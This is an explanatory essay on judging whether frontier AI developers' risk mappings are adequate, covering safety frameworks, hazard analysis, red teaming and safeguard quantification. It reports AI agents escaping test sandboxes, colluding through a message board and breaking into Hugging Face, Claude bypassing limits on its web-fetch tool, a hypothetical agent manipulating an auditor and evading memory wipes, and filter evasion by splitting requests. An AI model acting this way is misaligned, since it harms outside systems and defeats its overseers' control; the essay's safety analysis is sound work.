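# How to tell whether a frontier AI developer's risk mapping is adequate, and who should check it

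## What is a risk mapping, and when is it adequate?

A risk mapping is an AI developer's account of the harms its models could cause, the ways each harm could come about, and the measures that should prevent it. The phrase is a working name, not an industry term. The content is usually spread across a safety framework, a risk report, and system cards. The safety framework is the company's published policy for finding and reducing severe risks. In the risk report, the company argues how much risk its current models pose. System cards are technical descriptions released with new models. Anyone checking the mapping may first have to assemble it from these documents.

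The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies agreed to that May, define frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that can handle many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best in existence. The text is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Because the definition is relative, a model can stop counting as frontier AI when better ones appear, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

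### The parts of a mapping

Every entry in a mapping has an underlying harm pathway, the chain of steps that leads from a model's behaviour or use to a specific harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers write these chains out in full, as nuclear and aviation engineers do, so that experts can estimate each step separately. One step might be a criminal group using a language model to discover a weakness in a company's software. That discovery alone harms nobody, because the group still has to write working attack code, get into the network and do something harmful there. Each further step is another chance to stop them.

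A mitigation is any technical or organisational measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Some mitigations contain the model by controlling who can access it or which systems it can access. Others govern its use, such as filters on users' inputs and the model's outputs. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* adds a third kind, processes that produce positive evidence that a model able to cause harm will not do so, which were still mostly an aspiration in early 2025.

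Residual risk is the risk that remains once mitigations are in place, and risk tolerance is the most residual risk that a developer or regulator will accept. Campos and colleagues propose stating the tolerance as a likelihood and a severity over some period, for example no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

A tolerance also needs a baseline. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) estimates both marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to that from other developers' models, and absolute risk, which is the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The choice of baseline matters, since a model can look harmless by the marginal measure simply because its competitors are just as dangerous.

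### Where safety frameworks came from

The research organisation METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own that September. A few companies already had frameworks when the Seoul commitments were made. Signatories promised to publish one, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep risk below those thresholds. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), under names such as Preparedness Framework, Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Safety Framework. The promises were voluntary, but legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

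Developers' safety frameworks mostly describe procedures, and their risk mappings are incomplete. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five frameworks with international risk-management standards and found that the frameworks often don't state explicitly what counts as a risk or why a threshold was set where it was. A reader can learn that a company will strengthen its protections at a certain level of capability, but not how much risk should remain afterwards.

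The summary table in Anthropic's February report comes closer to a mapping. It covers four kinds of catastrophe, each with a description of the threat, the models' current capabilities, the current mitigations and an overall rating. The chapter on sabotage by AI models then works through eight named pathways, including poisoning the training data of future models. The table does not include the person answerable for each risk. Campos and colleagues recommend recording this in a risk register, a running list that gives each risk an owner, a level before and after mitigation, and a plan of action. With owners added, a mapping of three harms might look like this.

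| Harm | Pathway | Mitigation | Evidence for the mitigation | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a cyberattack | A criminal gets round the model's refusals; the model finds a software flaw and writes code to exploit it; the criminal breaks in and steals or destroys data | Filters that block requests for attack code | Share of hired testers who get past the filters; misuse that investigators find after release | Head of misuse prevention |
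| Theft of model weights | An intruder takes over an employee's computer, copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere | More than one person must approve access to the weights, and access expires | Result of a simulated break-in by outside specialists | Head of security |
| An internal agent acting outside its task | An agent in a test environment hits an obstacle, finds a way onto the open internet and tampers with other people's systems | Isolation of the test environment; a classifier that blocks attempts to leave it | Share of staged escape attempts that the classifier blocks | Head of internal deployment |

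Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run it. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself. The owners and the evidence here are invented, but the harms and mitigations have real counterparts. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for multi-party authorisation and temporary access to its weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier for them, and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. On cyberattacks, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says the company sees more danger in AI speeding up the whole course of an attack than in AI mass-producing exploits. An entry in the pathway column that ended at "writes the code" would therefore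 miss most of that danger.

### Four tests

The table could be wrong in several ways, and each gives a test of its adequacy. A row could be missing. A mitigation could be in the wrong row, or in the right row but too weak. A mitigation that was once strong enough could also no longer be.

A complete mapping lists every serious harm and every serious pathway to it. By Anthropic's own later account, its February 2026 report failed this test. The company runs classifiers that stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, those classifiers did not work on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report had a chapter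 on biological weapons but left out the contractor platforms. Anthropic wrote in August that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A search of the old conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company still corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low".

Deliberately leaving out a harm is different from overlooking it, but the developer should give a reason. The February report's four categories do not include cyberattack. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz still found the omission odd, though he granted that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify. Campos and colleagues propose that developers exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and that they record why.

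Connection means that each mitigation acts on a step of the pathway it is listed against. Suppose a developer lists its request filters as a defence against the theft of model weights. However good the filters are, they run on the developer's servers, and a thief would run the copied model elsewhere, so the filters wouldn't block any step of the pathway. A mitigation also fails this test if it acts too late. If an agent needs ten minutes to escape and do damage, and staff review its logs the next morning, the review will help with the clean-up but won't prevent the damage.

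Sufficiency means that the residual risk is within the tolerance. Suppose that without filters, a model would create a 20% chance per year of a cyberattack costing $500 million, and that the tolerance is 1%. Filters that stop nine in ten attackers reduce the risk to about 2%, which is still twice the tolerance. But if the test that produced the "nine in ten" figure counted attempts rather than attackers, the risk could be much higher. An attacker who can try ten times, with an independent 10% chance of success each time, gets through with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, which makes the residual risk about 13%.

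To make such judgements routine, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* pairs capability thresholds with protection thresholds. If an AI model reaches a set score on a test of dangerous capability, the protections must reach a set strength, and a model of the pathway to harm shows why that strength keeps risk below the tolerance. Any two of tolerance, capability and protection determine the third. The paper acknowledges that quantifying the link between capability and harm remains hard. The scheme also requires a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues knew of no developer in early 2025 that had set one explicitly, and the ratings in Anthropic's summary table are verbal ("very low", "very low but not negligible"). A mapping with no stated tolerance cannot fail the test of sufficiency, which is a reason to distrust it.

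Currency means that the account still holds after the model or its use has changed. Developers usually fail this requirement by still relying on a test that the models have outgrown. When a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous, the evidence is a test score. The Next Web reported that by August 2026 Anthropic's clearest evaluations had stopped registering gains in capability. Once that happens, an old reassuring result gives no information about the new model.

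The way a model is used can change while the model stays the same. In February, Anthropic considered serious sabotage very unlikely as long as models could not do complex work reliably and people reviewed what they did, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with little oversight. Six months later, its models were writing a large majority of the code that went into its products. Anthropic did raise its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It did so because of a run of incidents in cybersecurity tests, and said the change reflected increased uncertainty.

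### Doing what the policy says, and having a policy that works

Checking a mapping can mean a compliance audit or an adequacy review. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares what a developer did with what a law or the developer's own policy required. In an adequacy review, the reviewer assesses whether following that law or policy to the letter would keep risk within the tolerance. The Seoul signatories made this distinction when they promised to explain what part outsiders play in assessing "the adequacy of their safety framework" and "their adherence to that framework".

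Imagine a framework that promises biological-weapons filters on every product open to the public. The company installs them everywhere it promised to. An auditor samples the records, finds no lapse and signs off. Meanwhile thousands of contractors use the same model, unfiltered, through an internal system that the promise never mentioned. The developer has passed its compliance audit, and it should fail an adequacy review, since an attacker has only to get himself hired. The case is hypothetical but not far-fetched. Anthropic conceded in August that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. (Whether the real gap also breached the company's own policy is a separate question.)

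A developer can also breach its policy with almost no effect on safety. For example, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in October 2024, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes evaluations worse. That may be right, but an auditor who only checks dates can't tell whether six months is too long.

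The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for a third-party review about once a year that "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers may also comment on the reasoning in a risk report, but the policy requires this only if a report with significant redactions covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it. A clean annual review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic keeps its commitments, but very little evidence about whether those commitments are the right ones.

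### Why aircraft are easier

In aviation, regulators rather than manufacturers decide how much risk is too much. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit for catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers then trace each possible fault forward to its consequences, and each possible disaster back to its causes, to produce a figure they can compare with the limit.

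They can do this partly because they know what an aircraft is for, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a frontier system can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they attach and what other software it works with, and that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. Other people are still inventing uses for the model while the developer maps its risks, and some of them have bad intentions and time to adapt to each new filter. The mapping also has to begin before release because a model, unlike an aircraft that has not yet flown, can do harm during training or in a test environment, as in the third row of the table.

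Evidence from testing an AI model is less reliable than evidence from testing an aircraft wing because a capable model, unlike a wing, may recognise the test and change its behaviour. Anthropic also expects that models may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments. Analysts would then have to consider whether AI systems had manipulated the key evidence.

The document under review also changes often. Standards bodies typically review international standards about every five years, while Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. A reviewer who began reviewing version 3.2 at the end of April 2026 would have been two versions behind by 8 July, and one of the changes in between was to the threshold for novel biological weapons.

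## How can a developer find harms that its mapping leaves out?

Anthropic left its contractor platforms out of its February mapping because it had not thought of them as a place where harm could start. Rereading the mapping would not have revealed the gap, because every entry in it could be correct. To find such a gap, a developer has to look beyond the mapping, using other people's lists, a methodical analysis of its own systems, testers who work without a script, or experts who know things its staff don't.

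### Other people's lists

The easiest check is to compare the mapping with a published list of risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign, lists four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for further risks through a structured process that covers what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and what tools and access it has.

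The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared these measures with developers' frameworks from 2025. Even a list of four shows differences. Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation, but Anthropic's May 2025 policy left out highly persuasive models. After consulting experts, Anthropic had judged the capability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". Anthropic at least recorded its decision, but its reason falls short of the scientific agreement that Campos and colleagues would require for an exclusion.

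A developer can also check its mapping against longer lists. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, keeps a repository that sorts published AI risks by cause and by domain of harm. The group's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collects 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorts nearly all of them into 23 subcategories. A developer can pick a mitigation that it does not use and ask which harm the mitigation is meant to prevent, though many entries don't specify a risk. The collection also reflects what its 13 sources discuss. Testing and auditing accounts for 127 entries, while the sources rarely mention aligning models with human goals, which the MIT group considers fundamental to preventing catastrophe.

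A developer could use an AI model to make the comparison. When the MIT group tried this with mid-2025 assistants, the assistants skipped some mitigations, merged others and made a few up, so the researchers checked the entries by hand. Newer models are much better at such work, but any entry they skip could be a harm that the developer's mapping leaves out.

Lists mostly help a developer find missing categories. They would not have exposed the gap in Anthropic's February report, since no public list could have included the company's contractor platforms. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers' frameworks focus on what models can do and cover less systematically how, and in what setting, people get access to them. They also repeat a warning from earlier research that a taxonomy of risks can seem complete when it is not.

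### Analysing the system itself

Safety engineers in aviation, rail and car-making have systematic methods for finding hazards in a particular system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that frontier developers' frameworks at the time mentioned workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no such method. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is based on the premise that harm happens when the "controller" responsible for keeping a process within safe limits fails to do so. A controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent.

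The third row of the opening table can illustrate the method's four stages. In that row, an agent escapes from a test environment despite isolation and a classifier.

The analyst first identifies the loss, which here is damage to somebody else's computers. The analyst then identifies the hazard, a state of the system that leads to the loss if conditions are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that an agent under test can act on systems outside the test environment. The analyst then turns the hazard into a constraint that no agent under test may be able to act on those systems.

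Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. The head of internal deployment sets rules for the testing team, which starts the runs. The classifier blocks actions and alerts the on-call staff, who can stop a run. The diagram alone can expose a problem, such as alerts going to people who can't stop a run.

In the third stage, the analyst asks four questions about each order in the diagram. Here are possible answers for the order "on-call staff stop the test run".

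| Question | How the order becomes unsafe |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives it? | An agent has reached the internet, and staff let the run continue |
| What if giving it causes harm? | Staff stop the run in a way that erases the logs, and can't tell which other agents got out |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | Staff stop the run after the agent has tampered with an outside system |
| What if it lasts too long or not long enough? | Staff restart the tests before they know how the agent got out |

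Finally, the analyst asks why each of these might happen. Staff might let the run continue because the classifier does not cover this kind of test, so no alert arrives. The alert might go to a security engineer who sees odd network traffic and has no reason to think about the model's behaviour. Or the engineer might understand the problem but lack the authority to interrupt research before a deadline. Each explanation is a new pathway to add to the mapping, and stronger isolation would not stop the engineer from misreading the alert or give them the authority to act on it.

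Such entries are easy to write after the events of July 2026, so Mylius' trial, which came a year earlier, is better evidence. It used a scenario from an existing sketch of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the scenario, an AI company lets an agent of unknown trustworthiness run experiments on confidential code, while other models and a human auditor check its work. The danger is that the agent sends the code out of the company.

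Mylius started from a threat model with 18 hazards and traced one of them to four unsafe actions, with an explanation for each. In the first case, a team notices an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish research. In the second, a command to wipe the agent's memory fails, and nobody verifies the result. In the third, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve suspicious work. In the fourth, the agent keeps notes in company files that it has permission to edit, so it still has information that the wipe should have removed.

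These four are plausible and specific, and a list of dangerous capabilities would contain none of them. But the trial was a desk exercise on an imaginary company. No second group analysed the same scenario by ordinary brainstorming, so nobody knows how many of the four such a group would have found. The safety case that Mylius improved on was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius grants that other systematic methods might have done as well. As evidence of how much work the method takes, the paper cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the services' reliability, which is better understood than the behaviour of AI agents.

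Engineers have two older methods for finding things that break. In failure mode and effects analysis, they go through a system part by part, asking how each part could fail and what would follow. For the escaping agent, they would find a bug in the isolation software or a crash of the classifier. To build a fault tree, they start from the bad outcome and work back through the combinations of faults that could produce it. Meta's framework similarly starts from catastrophic outcomes and maps the causes that could lead to them.

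Unlike STPA, a fault tree can estimate how often an accident will happen. Suppose an undetected escape requires the isolation to fail and the classifier to miss the escape, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a run. If the two failures are independent, the tree gives one undetected escape in 10,000 runs. But agents that share what they learn could make the failures far from independent. Also, neither older method is good at finding accidents in which every part works. For example, the classifier could raise a correct alert and the engineer could follow the procedure exactly, but the procedure could allow the run to continue. The four questions cover that case directly. It makes sense to find pathways with STPA and then use a fault tree for those with measurable failure rates.

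### Testers and experts without a script

Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, examines the system itself, whereas an analyst with a diagram can examine only a description of it. Most red teams are given a specific goal, such as making a model explain how to build a weapon. In open-ended red teaming, testers are free to investigate anything strange, and the EU Code calls for this kind of testing to reveal unexpected behaviour.

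Even a small testing effort can find problems that a developer has missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A test that finds nothing is much less informative, because testers see only the systems they are shown and only the behaviour their tests happen to provoke.

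The OpenAI incident of July 2026 shows that harmful behaviour can depend on narrow conditions. OpenAI's agents were taking a very hard cybersecurity test of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. While the agents were breaking into other companies' systems, 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198. The worst behaviour also came from agents that spent an extraordinary amount of reasoning on a task. A red team that gave the same model solvable problems, or less time, might have seen nothing wrong.

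Developers can also search records of their models' past behaviour. After its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. The monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox, an isolated test environment, to reach forbidden external systems. They did find several mistakes in how staff had set up sandboxes. Models had taken advantage of these mistakes, but without compromising anything outside the sandboxes. This kind of search covers far more behaviour than a red team could provoke, but Anthropic was searching for escapes and faulty set-ups, a type of problem it already knew about.

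Outside experts can describe harms that have not happened yet. Meta's framework provides for workshops in which experts propose catastrophic outcomes, and the company then designs tests for any that are new. Anthropic has commissioned research reports and consulted specialists and forecasters. A virologist can explain which step of making a pathogen is hardest, and a former police officer can explain how criminals would divide up the work. Neither would know that a company has a contractor platform without filters unless someone told them, so experts need a description of the developer's systems as well as a question about their own field.

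The choice of experts also matters, because people who know a great deal about AI may know little about how to search for hazards. In a 2023 survey that the MIT group cites, leaders from AI companies, universities and civil society gave their views on 50 safety practices. Enterprise risk management drew the most "I don't know" answers, at 26%. A facilitator can help by using the Structured What-If Technique, a guided brainstorm in which prompts such as "timing" or "amount" lead to questions about what could go wrong. It also helps to have the experts write their own lists before they talk, because once they have heard each other's ideas, nobody can tell what each would have found alone.

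### Estimating what everybody missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and catching a second batch. If 60% of the marked fish turn up again, the second batch probably contains about 60% of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, works the same way when two teams search one system for hazards.

Suppose that team A lists 20 hazards, team B lists 15, and 12 are on both lists. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Team B found 12 of team A's 20, or 60%. If team B is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not team A found it, its 15 hazards are about 60% of the total, which is therefore 25. In symbols, with lists of n₁ and n₂ hazards and m in common:

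N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 hazards, so about two remain. If only 6 hazards were on both lists, team B would have found 30% of team A's hazards, and the estimated total would rise to 50. The combined list would be longer, at 29 hazards, but about 21 would remain to be found.

For small counts, statisticians often use a correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives about 25 and 47. Both formulas require a record of which hazards only the first team found, which only the second team found, and which both did. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers methods for inspectors who lack the count of joint finds, though the results are expected to be less precise. A developer that merges its teams' lists without keeping the originals loses that precision.

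The calculation depends on the teams being independent, and they seldom are. If both have read the same papers on AI risk, both will list the hazards in those papers, and the overlap will be large even if neither team was thorough. Suppose a company has 50 real hazards, 16 of them in the literature and 34 specific to the company. Team A finds all 16 published hazards and 4 of the others. Team B finds 12 published hazards and 3 of the others, different from team A's. The lists again have 20 and 15 entries with 12 in common, so the formula again gives 25. The teams would conclude that they had missed two hazards when they had actually missed 27.

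Other errors push the estimate up. If one team knows cybersecurity and the other biology, their lists will barely overlap, however well they search. If the teams describe the same hazard in different words, a match can go unnoticed. Missing two of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 25 to 30.

For decades, software engineers have used the method to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that many defects found by only one inspector imply that many remain. The evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. Eick and colleagues, who introduced it to software inspection, applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), nobody knew how many defects those documents contained, so the estimates could not be checked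 at the time. Later evaluations used modest datasets.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) reports that a systematic review identified three estimators as the most effective in software engineering. Two of them allow for some bugs being harder to find than others, which is the problem with the published and unpublished hazards above. The third allows for inspectors who differ in skill. None of this work concerned the hazards of AI models, which are vaguer than bugs and so harder to count. A small overlap therefore gives a developer good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that few hazards remain to be found.

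### What two incidents reveal

After an incident, a developer can test its mapping by checking whether the harm was missing from it, listed without a mitigation, or listed with a mitigation that failed. A developer that responds to every incident by strengthening a mitigation will never improve its search for harms.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened that July. During internal cybersecurity tests, agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Agents that should have worked separately had set up a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. (METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour separately.)

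The escape itself was a harm that OpenAI had listed, but the mitigation failed. Its technical report includes uncontrolled network activity among the risks that the isolation was meant to address. The company had tested the isolation, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody knew about.

Monitoring is a different case because OpenAI had this mitigation but did not use it here. Its monitors, which read the reasoning models write as they work, covered most internal use of coding agents but not these tests. The safeguards on its public products were also off, partly on purpose, since the tests measure what a model can do without them. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team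 more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. Even so, a mapping with a separate row for each place where models run would have shown an empty cell next to "internal cybersecurity tests".

OpenAI's mapping seems to have left out the cooperation between agents. The technical report calls it "unexpected", and the risks it lists for the isolation controls all concern network activity. This is an inference, since OpenAI may have had a fuller internal list. Still, the harm could have been foreseen. One of Mylius' 18 hazards was an agent that creates unauthorised communication channels, and in the fourth scenario an agent left notes for itself. OpenAI found that the agents' message boards often began when one agent left a note as a memory aid and other agents came across it.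 Mylius did not describe agents cooperating through such notes, but came close. But the analysis covered only deployed agents, so a company that had copied it faithfully would still have had no row for an incident during a test.

The human response also matches the STPA table, because staff first let the evaluation continue and then restarted it too soon. An internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the board, and on-call staff judged that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. After an outage in early July, the security team fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and the evaluation resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of the message board, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

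The cases Anthropic reported in October 2026 were much less serious and are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Anthropic's model, Claude, ran commands on a server with a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that was restricted or required payment, and bypassed limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

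The limits on the fetching tool were Anthropic's own mitigation, and they failed. The form looks more like a harm without a sufficient mitigation. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Such a drastic remedy suggests that little else reliably protected other people's websites from a model with web access.

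Whether these harms were listed depends on how severe a harm must be to be included. Anthropic's pilot risk report of 2025 covered only autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. One unwanted form falls far short of that, so a mapping of catastrophes can reasonably leave it out. But minor cases are evidence about major ones, because a model that works around a small restriction may also work around a larger one. In September, Anthropic wrote that the misaligned behaviour in its earlier cybersecurity incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack. The October cases were too mild to refute this, but they are a good reason to give such actions their own row in the mapping and count how often they happen.

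Incidents are a biased test of a mapping's completeness because they include only harms that have already happened and that somebody noticed. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many public incident databases have a further bias because they rely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract attention over those that are most likely or most severe.

### Can a developer ever show that nothing is missing?

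A developer cannot find every harm that its mapping leaves out. People keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, and every method has limits that somebody chose. Mylius's method, for example, stopped at deployment. Mylius argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain of having found every significant risk. That is convincing, but it does not follow that a systematic method is enough to make anyone certain.

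A developer can make a narrower claim that others can check by stating which of its systems it searched, how and when it searched them, who did the searching, and what a second team found that the first had missed. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register record its scope, assumptions, identification methods and every later change. If Anthropic's February report had listed the systems searched, a reader who knew how AI companies train their models might have asked why the contractor platforms were not on the list.

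Since some harms will stay unlisted, the developer also needs mitigations that work even if nobody has foreseen how a harm would happen. OpenAI has adopted one since the incident. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to know what the agents are doing or why. If that rule had been in force on 27 June, and the alert had counted as severe, staff would have had to pause the tests two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

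## How can a developer test whether its mitigations are enough?

A developer may have listed every serious harm and still have safeguards that are too weak. To find out, it has to use test results to support a claim about the real world, such as "fewer than 20 people a year will use our model to break into a company". It models the pathway to the harm, measures what the AI model can do and how well each mitigation works, estimates the remaining risk, and compares that risk with its tolerance. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that developers typically add mitigations without estimating how much risk these remove.

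### From a test score to a required strength

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* names two kinds of signal that a developer measures. A key risk indicator is a signal of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a signal of how well the mitigations work, such as the share of misuse attempts they block. The framework's paired thresholds for capability and protection apply to these indicators.

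Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts a year to use a model for break-ins, and that the developer tolerates 20 successes. (The numbers are invented.) Let c be the share of attempts that would succeed if nothing blocked them, and b the share that the safeguards block. The developer needs

1,000 × c × (1 − b) ≤ 20, or b ≥ 1 − 0.02/c

| Share of unblocked attempts that succeed (risk indicator) | Successes a year without safeguards | Share that safeguards must block (control indicator) |
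|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0% |
| 10% | 100 | 80% |
| 50% | 500 | 96% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 98% |

The requirement tightens quickly. Safeguards that let through 20% of attempts are just good enough for the model in the 10% row, but for the model in the 50% row they let through five times as many as they should.

The 20 has to come from outside the calculation. The same is true of the acceptable level of risk in *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for continually updating estimates of AI risk.

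The share c is also hard to obtain because no benchmark measures how often real criminals would succeed. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts to link benchmark results to real-world risk. The panel might decide which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. If the safeguards cannot be made as strong as the model's score then requires, the developer must pause development until they can. They add that few mitigations exist for the gravest risks, so in practice a developer often has more control over its model's capabilities than over the strength of its safeguards.

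### Two filters that each block 90%

In the last row of the table, every unblocked attempt succeeds and the safeguards must block 98% of attempts. Suppose the developer has one filter on users' requests and another on the model's answers, and each blocks 90% of attempts when tested alone. If their failures are independent, 100 of the 1,000 attempts get past the request filter, and the answer filter stops 90 of those. The remaining 10 succeed, which is half of the 20 the developer tolerates.

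But the same skilled tenth of attempts might get past both filters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, warns that users can get round filters built on language models by splitting a malicious request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. If each step looks harmless, each answer may too, and the attempt passes the answer filter for the same reason it passed the request filter. If all the skilled attempts pass both filters, 100 succeed, which is five times the tolerance. Testing each filter separately would give 90% whether or not the same attempts get past both, so the developer couldn't tell from those tests which case it is in.

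The mitigations are enough only if the answer filter stops at least 80 of the 100 attempts that beat the request filter. Even a weak correlation between the two filters' failures is dangerous, because at 0.11 the number of attempts that beat both filters already reaches the limit of 20.

The developer therefore has to test the filters together. If testers make about 150 attempts against the pair and all of them fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of attempts get through, because 0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 0.05. This holds only if the testers' attempts resemble real ones. Testers who don't know the trick of splitting requests would get the same result whether or not the trick works.

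The problem goes beyond filters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, an assumption it calls "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so a criminal who gets help with one step of an attack is likely to get help with the next. A risk model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Estimating all these correlations takes so much work that it may be better to build a smaller model.

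### How developers test safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations describes a two-stage process. Developers first assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they apply mitigations, test them, and decide whether the residual risk is acceptable.

Developers may test each safeguard alone to find weak components, then test the safeguards together, which can reveal failures that occur only when sound components are combined. For the combined tests, they can use in-house teams, hired red teams, outside researchers, and bounty programmes that pay people for finding flaws. The Forum acknowledges that in-house teams know the system well but may share the organisation's blind spots. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, for example by letting them send more requests, so that the results are more likely to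 overstate the risk than understate it.

Developers have made less progress in using these results to estimate residual risk. The Forum says only "some" have begun to explore this. Its example of a documented argument is Anthropic's report on the safeguards for Claude 4, in which the company explains why it considered the remaining risk low enough and what has to stay true for the safeguards to keep working. The Forum describes practices but sets no threshold for passing, so a developer could adopt all of them and still not know whether its safeguards are enough.

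### Measuring safeguards by the time they cost

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the missing steps for an imaginary developer. It measures a safeguard by how much of an attacker's time it takes up. Unlike a blocking rate, this measure accounts for attackers who keep trying.

Experts on the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the protected model to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has succeeded with over time. Testers keep their accounts throughout, because bans would reduce the time they spend looking for vulnerabilities and make the results erratic. Instead, the developer adds a time penalty for every ban a tester would have received. A separate group of testers measures how long it takes to get round a ban.

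The next step is to work out how much harm the delay prevents. Yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

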